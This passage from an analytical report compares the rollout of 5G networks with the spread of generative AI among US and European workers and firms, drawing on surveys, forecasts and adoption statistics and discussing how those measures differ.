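Operators also needed places to put transmitters. CCS Insight's *Mobile Broadband Set to Dominate 5G Adoption* warned in 2017 that 5G would require significantly more sites than 4G, and that access to land and street furniture, such as lamp posts, would be an obstacle. A new site can need a permit from the local authority and an agreement with the owner. In 2018 the FCC gave US local authorities 60 days to decide on small transmitters on existing structures and 90 days for those on new ones.

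Operators avoided part of the problem by adding 5G to masts and frequencies they already used. Spectrum sharing lets 4G and 5G run in the same band, so an operator can extend 5G coverage without waiting for an auction. Zawya (2019) reported Ericsson's estimate that 5G would cover 45% of the world's population at the end of 2024, or could cover 65% with spectrum sharing. Later figures imply that coverage reached about 55%. Ericsson next forecast coverage of up to 65% by the end of 2025, but it was about 60% by then, even though subscriptions had exceeded their forecast.

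This approach gave many people 5G without much of its extra capacity. By late 2026, operators outside mainland China had upgraded only about 40% of their sites to mid-band 5G. Ericsson expects 5G to cover 90% of Europeans by the end of 2026, but mid-band 5G to cover only 70%. In North America, mainland China and India, both figures are between 90% and 95%, and in Africa both are about 20%. Where operators could reuse old sites and frequencies, spectrum and permits seem to have limited the quality of 5G more than the number of subscribers.

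European operators also faced a dispute over suppliers. CCS Insight reported in 2019 that Vodafone and BT had warned that government bans on Huawei's equipment would delay 5G by more than a year. In 2020 the UK government ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

### Standalone networks and slicing

In 2016 Ericsson's strategy chief, Ulf Ewaldsson, said that 5G would "accelerate the digital transformation in many industries", partly through automation and connected devices. CCS Insight was more doubtful, predicting in 2017 that mobile broadband would still account for 99% of 5G connections in 2025 and that critical uses such as self-driving cars would take longer to arrive.

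Many of the promised industrial uses depend on standalone 5G, which combines 5G radios with a 5G core, the central system that identifies customers and directs their data. Most operators began by adding 5G radios to their 4G core, which was relatively quick and gave phones faster downloads. A 5G core makes it easier to guarantee performance and reduce delays.

By November 2026 about 390 operators had launched 5G, but only about 100 had launched standalone 5G. Ericsson (2025) had already counted more than 90 a year earlier. Yet Baburajan reports 2.12 billion standalone subscriptions for 2026, about 60% of all 5G subscriptions, because some very large operators in China and India use standalone networks. Most standalone subscribers are people with phones, so the 60% share is not evidence of industrial use.

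Ericsson has lowered its forecasts for standalone 5G subscriptions. In June 2026 it predicted 3.9 billion for 2031, slightly fewer than it had six months before, citing slower adoption in Latin America, Europe and the Middle East and moderate growth in India. In November it predicted only 3.77 billion for 2032. *Ericsson sees six-fold jump in uplink demand* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Ericsson urged operators not to repeat the costly delays to standalone 5G when they build 6G. Ericsson would profit from earlier orders, but its falling forecasts support the claim that operators have been slow.

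Network slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones, each with its own guaranteed level of service. A broadcaster at a crowded stadium could buy a slice so that traffic from spectators' phones doesn't interrupt its camera feeds. The Japanese operator SoftBank tested this in 2026 by running five slices on the same equipment at a major sporting event.

Commercial slicing is growing quickly from a low base. In late 2025 Ericsson's researchers found 118 examples, 65 of which had become commercial services, according to IEEE Techblog's *Highlights of Ericsson’s Mobility Report* (2025). Ericsson (2025) counted 33 operators selling them. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s June 2026 Mobility Report Highlights + AI impact on network traffic* (2026) reports 84 services by June 2026. By November there were 106, sold by 46 operators. Those 46 are still fewer than one in eight operators with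 5G. Some of the services are add-ons for consumers, and the count does not show how many customers have bought one.

### Private networks and industrial devices

A private network serves one organisation, such as a mine or a car factory, and lets it control coverage and keep data on site. The GSA, an association of equipment suppliers, has counted more than 2,000 private mobile networks, according to IEEE Techblog. That count includes 4G networks, so fewer than that use 5G. Even the full count is tiny compared with the number of factories, ports, mines and warehouses worldwide.

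Industrial buyers also lacked suitable devices, as phone customers had in the early years of 3G. A sensor that sends a few readings an hour doesn't need an expensive 5G modem. Engineers designed RedCap, a simpler version of 5G, for such equipment, but only 14 operators had launched it by spring 2026. Ericsson expects an even cheaper version to reach its full commercial potential only from 2028, and says it must match 4G modules that cost a few dollars. Until then, most firms with simple sensors have little reason to choose 5G.

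CCS Insight predicted much of this. In 2017 it expected 4G to meet the needs of most connected devices for several years, and in 2019 it described industrial buyers as relatively cautious. It forecast that connected devices would make up less than 2% of 5G connections in 2025. In 2019 Ericsson forecast five billion connected devices across all mobile generations by the end of 2025. There were about 4.5 billion, 10% fewer than forecast.

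Slow replacement of equipment probably matters too. Industrial machines can last for decades, far longer than phones, and many already have a working cable or Wi-Fi connection. To benefit from 5G, a factory may have to install new equipment, rewrite its control software and retrain its staff, much as firms had to do before they could take orders online in 2000.

### Revenue and economic gains

Forecasts of 5G revenue are harder to check than forecasts of subscriptions. ABI Research (2016) predicted nearly $200 billion in total service revenue by 2026 from 500 million subscribers using 5G at centimetre and millimetre wavelengths. 5G probably passed 500 million subscribers years ago if "centimetre" includes the mid-band frequencies around 3.5 gigahertz, but the forecast was probably far too high if the term means only the much higher frequencies that analysts then associated with 5G.

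5G revenue can also grow while operators earn nothing extra. When a customer moves from a $40 4G plan to a $40 5G plan, 5G revenue rises by $40 and 4G revenue falls by the same amount. TechInsights' *Worldwide Cellular User Forecast 2023-2028* describes operators as betting on 5G to lift revenue and predicts that 5G will bring in 69% of service revenue by 2028. Operators could reach that share without any growth in total revenue.

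Total income is the better test. Mobile operators worldwide took in just over $1 trillion in 2019 and about $1.1 trillion in 2023, an increase smaller than inflation. They have also been buying less equipment. Global sales of radio network equipment fell from $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2025, according to figures from the research company Omdia cited by IEEE Techblog. The decline fits CCS Insight's 2017 warning that operators lacked a clear business case for 5G, but it doesn't prove that 5G disappointed them, because spending usually falls after the main construction phase of a new generation.

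The best-known forecast of 5G's effect on the wider economy came from a 2017 study by the research company IHS, which the chipmaker Qualcomm commissioned. It estimated that 5G would enable $12.3 trillion of sales a year by 2035, with manufacturing as the largest part. Even in 2035 the total will be difficult to check, because a sale that 5G "enables" might have happened anyway over 4G or a cable. The slow start in industry makes the forecast look less likely, since so much of the predicted gain depends on factories.

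### Where the earlier curves helped

4G was a good guide to the number of 5G subscriptions because both generations reached people mainly through new phones. CCS Insight used 4G's growth to forecast 2025 subscriptions eight years ahead, before any 5G network had opened, and its forecast was only about half a year behind actual growth. The least accurate forecasters expected 5G to spread more slowly than 4G for specific reasons, such as complex equipment or China's unusual history. Forecasters could not use 4G's growth to predict when 5G would launch, and it was little help in predicting how much data each person would use.

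Phone subscriptions could not show how quickly industry would adopt 5G, because they had never measured industrial use. The early years of 3G were a more useful guide, since operators then, as with 5G, built networks before customers had suitable devices or a strong reason to pay. In 2017, CCS Insight forecast that 5G phones would follow the 4G pattern and that most industrial uses would take much longer. The forecast held up well because it treated phones and industry separately.

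## People using generative AI, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free website, so most people could try it on a phone or computer they already owned. That year, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access, according to census data that Bick and colleagues cite. By the spring of 2025, half of working-age Americans were using generative AI.

### The main US survey

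The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the survey that researchers most often use to compare AI with older technologies. In 2024 they added questions on generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The first two full rounds, in August and November 2024, drew 5,014 and 5,329 responses. The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample, so the economists weight the answers to match the Census Bureau's monthly household survey on characteristics such as age, education, employment and occupation.

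A new survey of generative AI use follows the wording of old Census questions. In 1984, Census interviewers asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. The new survey defines generative AI, gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asks, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Another question covers use outside work.

People who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. In December 2024, Bick and colleagues put their questions to a different company's panel and found that 40.7% used generative AI, almost the same as the 39.6% in their original survey. But both panels were online and could share the same bias. Pew provides a better check because it samples postal addresses and includes people without internet access. It found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues found 29% later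 that year.

According to a February 2025 working paper, 26.5% of workers used generative AI for their job about two years after ChatGPT's release. In 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, 25% of workers used a computer. The gap was much wider outside work, where 34% of adults used AI, compared with 5% who had used a computer at home in 1984. Overall use of AI, at work or outside it, was also higher than early use of the internet, which about 20% of Americans used two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

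AI users in 2024 also resembled computer users in 1984. In both years, graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use the new technology at work, and workers over 50 were less likely to use it than younger ones. But AI use varied less by occupation, ranging from 15% to 50% across broad groups, while computer use in 1984 was above 50% in three groups and below 10% in two.

### Why the published figures are higher

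*Management Science* published the study in 2026 with revised estimates. Bick and colleagues raised the share of working-age adults who used generative AI in late 2024 from 39.6% in the working paper to 45%. They raised their estimate of weekly use at work in the same months from 23% to 27%.

The increase comes from an experiment with question order. The original survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. In August 2025 the researchers randomly assigned some respondents to a version that asked about use first and let non-users say afterwards that they had never heard of it. Awareness was 79.6% with the old order and 88.4% with the new one. Among people who had heard of generative AI, similar shares used it in both groups, so the old order had missed users as well as non-users. Bick and colleagues suspect that some respondents said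 no because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

The researchers then reweighted the 2024 answers, which raised the estimates of use by five to six points. This assumes that the old question missed the same proportion of users a year earlier. Awareness measured with the old order barely changed between August 2024 and August 2025, which supports the assumption. The correction also makes the comparison with computers fairer, because the 1984 question had no such filter.

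The published version also says that AI spread faster at work than the PC, while the working paper said "as fast as". The wording changed later than the estimates did. An October 2025 revision, which Bick and colleagues issued through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, already had the 45% figure but kept the older wording. The stronger claim seems justified if one accepts their starting dates, since the corrected share of workers using AI after two years is about 32%, seven points above the PC's share after three years.

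Mixing the versions distorts the trend. Comparing the working paper's 26.5% with the latest figure for work use would overstate growth since 2024 by about 40%.

### Growth since 2024

The researchers now repeat the survey every quarter. The work figures below come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the overall figures from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

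| | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using it for their job | 33.3% | 31.0% | 32.7% | 35.1% | 37.4% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| Adults using it for any purpose | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 57.9% | 61.8% |

The dip in work use at the end of 2024 may be sampling error, since each round covers only a few thousand workers. Growth in work use has since picked up, from about four percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2025 to almost eight in the next nine months. Neither series shows the slowdown that comes before a ceiling, so fitting a curve to them would reveal little about where adoption will level off.

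Gallup's polls give somewhat higher figures for work. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and that 15% used it daily. When Gallup began asking in the second quarter of 2023, overall use was 21%, according to TechDefused's *Half of American workers now use AI on the job, Gallup finds*. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, an advantage over the Bick survey. But it asks about AI of any kind, and eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) shows that the possible answers range from "daily" to "less than once per year", so Gallup's figures may include people who hardly use AI.

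These series start too late to show when use passed 10%, but they do allow a comparison of the time from launch to 50%:

| | Years from launch to 50% |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, US adults aged 18 to 64 | About 2½ |
| UK 4G, subscriptions relative to population | About 3 |
| Korean broadband, households | 3½ to 4½ |
| US smartphones, adults | 5½ to 10 |
| US internet, people aged 3 and over | 6 to 8 |
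| US home broadband, adults | 9 to 11 |

The survey leaves out people over 64, who make up more than a fifth of US adults, and this makes AI use look more common than it is. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* notes that people of retirement age use AI less. If a quarter of those over 64 used it, the share of all adults using it would have reached 50% only around the start of 2026. That is still a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, close to the time 4G took in the UK and much less than the American rollouts took.

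### Choosing a starting date

All of these comparisons date AI from ChatGPT's release. Esposito and Zhang instead start in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an earlier model that continued whatever text a user gave it. They divide each technology's history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For AI, they assign these stages to AlexNet (a 2012 image-recognition system), GPT-2 and ChatGPT, respectively.

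The table uses these dates to calculate how long each technology took to reach roughly 45% of workers. The computer reached 46% in 1993. The internet reached about 42% in 2001 and 45% of workers aged 25 and over in 2003.

| Counted from | Generative AI | Computer | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 13½ years (2012) | 22 years (1971) | – |
| First usable product | 7 years (2019) | 16 years (1977) | 6½ to 8½ years (1995) |
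| Mass standard | 3½ years (2022) | 12 years (1981) | – |

AI spread through workplaces about twice as fast as the internet if we count from the release of ChatGPT, and at about the same pace if we count from GPT-2. AI spread faster than the computer in every row of the table, though by a smaller factor when the count starts earlier.

The earlier date is worth considering because counting from when a product takes off leaves out the slow years before it, which makes any technology look fast. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that the PC's spread would look slower if they counted from 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale. They also say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the year of each technology's first mass-market product.

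But GPT-2 was a poor match for the first personal computers or the commercial internet. It had no chat window, and using it usually took some programming. An office worker in 2019 had little reason to try it, whereas small businesses were already buying the Apple II to run spreadsheets by the end of the 1970s. If AI adoption is dated from a tool mainly for researchers and programmers, then internet adoption should be dated from well before 1995, since researchers had already been using the internet for two decades. Esposito and Zhang's finding that AI matched the internet's pace at work depends on choosing an early start date for AI and a late one for the internet.

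Measuring the time between two fixed levels of adoption avoids having to choose a starting date. The share of workers using generative AI rose from 33% to 45% in 21 months. Computers took about five years to cover the same range, judging by Census surveys in 1984, 1989 and 1993. The internet took nearly four, after a rough correction for the 2001 change in the Census question. In this range, generative AI has therefore spread two to three times as fast as either.

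The starting date still matters for other forecasts. A forecast of how fast people will take up a product already on sale should count from its public release. If a technology exists only as a research prototype, the forecast also has to include the time until a usable product appears, which was nearly four years in the case of GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

### Users worldwide

ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024, or about 4% of the world's population. In October 2025, Sam Altman said it had more than 800 million. ChatGPT therefore took about three years to reach roughly 10% of the world's population, slightly less time than 5G took. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. These company figures may count someone with two accounts twice, and they leave out people who use only other companies' products, including most users in China,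 where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

Adoption differs widely within Europe. Figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, show that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025, as had 63.8% of those aged 16 to 24 (Watanabe, 2026, *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*). In the 16 countries that Watanabe studied in detail, use ranged from 17% in Turkey and 18% in Romania to 47% in Estonia. Greece was at 44%, a level its internet use didn't reach until 2010. This is further evidence that a country's uptake of one technology doesn't reliably predict its uptake of the next, although Watanabe also cites a study by the EU agency Eurofound in which the ranking of countries partly matched earlier rankings.

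The American figure for late 2025 was about 56%, but part of the gap with the EU comes from differences between the surveys. Eurostat includes people up to age 74 and asks only about use in the previous three months.

### Education gaps in Europe

Graduates usually take up new technologies first. Bick and colleagues compared education gaps for AI and the PC a similar time after each launched, so their comparison mixes how fast each technology spread with how unequally it spread. Watanabe instead compared AI and the internet at similar levels of use.

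Watanabe matched each country's share of people using generative AI in 2025 to the year when its share using the internet was closest. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, and the closest internet figure was 36.6%, in 2003. Watanabe kept only countries where the two shares were within five percentage points, which left 16 of 35, and then measured the gap in use between people with a higher education and people who had not completed upper secondary school.

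| Spain | Higher education | Low education | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2025 | 50.6% | 20.2% | 30.4 points | 2.5 |
| Internet, 2003 | 71.2% | 14.9% | 56.3 points | 4.8 |

Spain is typical of the 16 countries. The internet's median gap was 56.4 points, about twice generative AI's 28.6, and AI had the smaller gap in 15 of the countries.

The size of this difference is uncertain, partly because Europe now has many more graduates than in the mid-2000s. If Europe had had today's mix of education levels in 2003, overall internet use would have been higher, so AI would be matched with an earlier year, when fewer graduates were online. Watanabe tried two kinds of matching that account for education levels and found that AI's gap was only about 10 to 11 points smaller than the internet's in the seven or eight countries that could still be compared.

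The result is weaker still as a ratio. In the median country, highly educated people were about 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI, and 3.9 times as likely to use the internet. The ratio was lower for AI in 13 of the 16 countries. But five countries had been matched to the first year of their internet data, and without them the count was 9 of 11, which could be chance (p = 0.065). Ratios also swing widely when few people in the less educated group use a technology. In Romania in 2006, only 1.7% of that group used the internet, so the ratio was almost 39. In Malta, the gap for AI was smaller than the gap for the internet in percentage points but larger as a ratio.

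Age could also distort the comparison, because Eurostat classifies teenagers who are still at school as having low education. In Latvia this group used AI more than the population as a whole. But among people aged 25 to 54, Watanabe still found a smaller percentage-point gap for AI in all 12 countries with enough data.

The matching also excludes countries where the internet spread early, including Germany, France and Sweden, because their internet use was already above their 2025 AI use when the data began. For the remaining countries, it is fairly safe to say that the percentage-point gap is smaller for AI than for the internet, but not that it is half as large. Free access on devices people already own is a plausible reason, though Watanabe did not test it. Internet banking also reached people who already had a connection, but its gap was not clearly smaller than that of the internet itself.

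### Share of working time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, argue that counting users exaggerates how far it has spread. They cite an early estimate from the Bick survey that workers used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours in 2024.

The range is wide because respondents choose from broad categories. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several days but not every day, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. That could mean as little as 15 minutes on two days, or 1.25% of working hours, or as much as an hour on four days, or 10%. Across all workers, with non-users counted as zero, the range was 1.3% to 5.4% in the working paper's data for November 2024 and 1% to 7% in the published version.

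The researchers' quarterly series uses the midpoint of the two bounds. That midpoint rose from 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. In a 40-hour week, 6.3% is about two and a half hours, averaged over users and non-users. Workers also said AI saved them 2.2% of their hours, or a little under an hour a week, up from 1.6%. They may misjudge how long their work would have taken without it.

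The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but most of the increase in AI-assisted work hours seems to come from new users. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week rose from 26.4% in November 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing assisted hours by these shares suggests that the average weekly user spent about 16% of working time with AI in both periods. Early adopters may still have increased their use if newcomers use AI less and pull the average down.

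Use is heavier in some jobs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in computer and mathematical occupations rose from 9.2% to 15.1% over the same period. Most of that rise came in the last two quarters, and the share was still 9.7% at the end of 2025, so the rise may partly reflect a small sample.

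Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a headline figure such as "45% of workers" is a poor measure of how much work AI does. But it is hard to judge whether 6.3% of hours is high or low, because the Census Bureau did not ask people in the 1980s how long they used their computers. Hours also become a less reliable measure as people hand longer tasks to AI. Survey respondents report the time they spend "actively using" it, so someone who gives an AI agent an instruction and returns an hour later may report only a few minutes.

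### Occupations and tasks

Another way to measure the depth of adoption is to count the tasks for which people use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a US government database. The workers marked the tasks they did and those for which they regularly used generative AI.

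The researchers describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but only 16% of occupations had more than 70% of workers using it. Fewer than 3% of individual tasks had a majority of workers using AI, and none exceeded 70%, according to a summary with the same title from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026). The most common use, reading documents to gather technical information, had a share of 61%. In occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people therefore use it for different parts of the job.

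People who do the same work still differ widely in their use of generative AI, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suited AI were also more likely to use it outside work. In 2002, the Commerce Department similarly inferred that people learned to use the internet at work and then wanted it at home. In both cases, the people who started early may simply have had more to gain.

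If learning is the main obstacle, use should deepen as people gain experience, but some jobs have barriers that experience alone will not remove, such as a ban on putting patients' records into a chatbot. One common measure, based on the tasks in each job, predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit AI use in work with sensitive records.

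## Firms using AI, 2023 to 2026

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three US surveys that put AI adoption at work at about 18%, 41% and 78% in late 2025. All three figures could be roughly right because the surveys count different things.

| Survey | Who answers | How it counts | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses | Every firm equally | 18% |
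| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick and colleagues) | Individuals | Every worker equally | 41% (generative AI only) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Senior executives | Each firm in proportion to its staff | 78% (any AI), 54% (large language models) |

### Why the surveys disagree

The Census survey counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of the workforce. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of the workforce.

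Suppose 20% of firms with fewer than 250 employees use AI, and 80% of larger firms do. Then about 21% of firms use AI, but 54% of workers have an employer that uses it. If half the staff at those employers use AI themselves, a survey of workers would show 27%. A figure weighted by staff will usually exceed a figure for workers because it counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including staff who don't use it themselves. Allen therefore treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

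Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted explain most of the disagreement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census Bureau paper published a month later, weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the adoption rate from 18% to only 32%. This suggests that firm size accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' figure.

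British data support the same conclusion. British executives who were asked the same questions as the Americans put adoption at 71%. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees and 49% of those with 250 or more used AI. Both figures are well below 71%, even though the ONS asked about half a year later, so the mix of small and large firms is unlikely to explain the gap.

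Several other differences probably contribute:

- The Census survey asks about the previous two weeks, so it misses occasional use.
- Firms may not think of their employees' chatbots as the firm using AI. When the Census Bureau asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, 23% of firms said yes, and those firms accounted for 41% of employment.
- About one in ten Census respondents answered that they did not know.
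- Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.
- The Census Bureau gets about 20,000 responses from each round of 200,000 businesses, and those that reply may differ from those that don't.

Some large firms were also using AI long before ChatGPT. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, uses a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms that asked about five technologies, including machine learning, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, but the share was just over 18% when weighted by employment. A broad question about AI therefore covers older systems as well as chatbots, which may be partly why the executives' figure for any AI is 24 points above their figure for large language models.

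*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which runs a platform for business spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers. Payment data also miss the use of free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

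### The Census series and its breaks

The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI about every two weeks since September 2023, so its survey is the best record of change over time, although the Bureau has changed the question twice. The figures for 2023 and October 2025 come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the later ones come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

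| What the question asked about | Period | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | October 2025 | About 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | Early November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | Late September 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | Late October 2026 | 25.0% |

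Under the original wording, a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no, because the chatbot did not help make bread. The broader wording covers marketing, accounts and every other function. A series that joined the two would therefore show a jump of seven points within weeks, much like the false surge in internet use at work in 2001.

The third wording of the question followed a presidential order that renamed AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces all three versions and wonders whether the new term will affect the results. The examples in the question also changed, from techniques such as machine learning to uses such as coding and customer service. The answers have barely changed so far.

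The 2025 change in the survey question also makes growth look faster than it was. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fitted a trend to answers to the original question and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. On the broader question, adoption rose by 7.3 points in under eleven months, or about 8 points a year. But about 1.7 times as many firms initially counted as users under the broader question. Multiplying the earlier 4.4 points by 1.7 gives 7.5, so most of the apparent acceleration after 2025 comes from the wording.

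Allen's growth figures imply that about 5.7% of firms answered yes to the original question in September 2024, which would be about 10% on the broader question using the same multiplier. Firms would then have taken nearly two years from ChatGPT's release to reach 10%, and another two to reach about 25%. The September 2024 date for 10% could be off by some months, because the new wording raised measured adoption by different amounts across industries, including 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing.

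Short-term movements in the series have also misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI adoption falling among large companies, from about 14% to 12%. When Willison updated the chart a year later, adoption on the broader question had risen among firms with 250 or more employees, from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. Adoption among the smallest firms, with one to four employees, was 23%, slightly higher than among those with five to nine.

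US firms predicted their own AI adoption fairly well over six months. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 22% expected to be using AI six months later, and actual use from May to July 2026 ranged from just under 20% to just under 22%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports similar expectations, between 20% and 23%, in the months up to May.

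### The doubling in Britain

The UK government's survey shows faster growth than the US one. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using at least one AI technology doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. The survey consisted of telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). ONS's separate survey of firms with at least ten employees found a rise from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. In both surveys, about a third of British firms used AI in 2026, although the surveys cover different sizes of firm.

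British firms' stated plans were a poor guide to how fast they would adopt AI. In the first survey, only 5% of businesses planned to adopt it, yet adoption doubled over the next year, rising by 16 percentage points. The share who said AI was not relevant to them fell from 51% to 38%, and the share with no current plans fell from 29% to 24%. Many firms seem to have changed their minds about AI rather than carried out a plan. The answer "not relevant" partly reflected what people knew at the time, as did the answers of households that said in 2001 that they didn't want the internet.

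Most business use of AI in Britain remains limited. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools to be of high or critical importance to their operations. In the ONS data, the average adopter used 1.4 AI technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026, and only 10% of adopters with ten or more employees said they used AI extensively. The number of technologies is a crude measure, since a firm could rebuild its whole business around one of them, but the 10% figure comes from a direct question about the extent of use.

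### Effects on costs, productivity and jobs

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The share was 78% in the United States, and the American Action Forum reports that Australia's was the lowest, at 59%. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

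More than 90% of the firms reported that AI had not affected how many people they employed over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. But they expected larger effects over the next three years.

The British government survey seems to contradict this, because half of its adopters reported a modest gain in productivity. Part of the difference is that Yotzov and colleagues' 89% includes firms that don't use AI. But even if every firm that noticed an effect used AI, those firms would be only about 16% of users.

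The definition of productivity probably matters more. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. If an accountant uses AI to save two hours a week and spends them checking more invoices, the accountant is more productive, but the firm's sales and staff numbers stay the same. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found a similar gap in a survey of US executives, who perceived greater benefits from AI than the measured gains showed.

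Firms have reported lower costs less often than higher productivity. In the British survey, 24% of adopters reported lower costs, 64% saw no immediate effect and 9% reported higher costs. Baslandze and colleagues concluded that the gains in American firms came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit, though they were estimating what profits would have been without it.

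The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said it had increased employment and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. Firms with very different numbers of employees gave similar answers, so the many small firms in the average do not appear to mask a different result among large employers. The question misses some effects, because a manager may not think of an unfilled vacancy as a reduction caused by AI, and the survey cannot include firms that have not yet opened.

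Deeper use may have larger effects. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job losses if they had put AI into more business functions and invested more in it. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between job losses and employees' use of AI for individual tasks. A firm that is already restructuring may both expand its use of AI and cut jobs, so the pattern does not prove that AI caused the losses. Still, it suggests that today's averages, which mostly describe light use, are weak evidence about what heavier use would do.

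### Growth inside organisations that already use AI

Surveys rarely measure how much a firm uses AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. All the researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and the records exclude free accounts and competitors' products.

Use, measured by output tokens (the amount of text the system produced), rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had signed up by June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold. If total use in June 2025 is set at 1, it grew by about 6, and use by these existing customers grew by about 3, so they account for about half the increase.

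Organisations' use of AI accelerated in early 2026, regardless of when they had become customers. If the cause were staff gradually learning what AI can do, organisations that joined in 2024 should have sped up earlier than those that joined in 2025. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at once, and better models or new features are the obvious candidates. Learning may still have mattered, since experienced organisations might be readier to use an improvement. This growth also differs from the spread of a fixed product, because what organisations were adopting had changed. Output tokens are an imperfect measure of use, as newer models may write longer answers.

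The researchers also matched accounts to the finances of US public companies. The median company with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies without it. Adopters had typically invested more in research and in organisational capacity, which the study estimated from past spending on sales, management and administration. When the researchers excluded technology companies and other heavy spenders on research, the link between adoption and organisational investment halved and was no longer statistically significant. Larger companies were more likely to sign up, but those that did used the product less per employee than smaller adopters.

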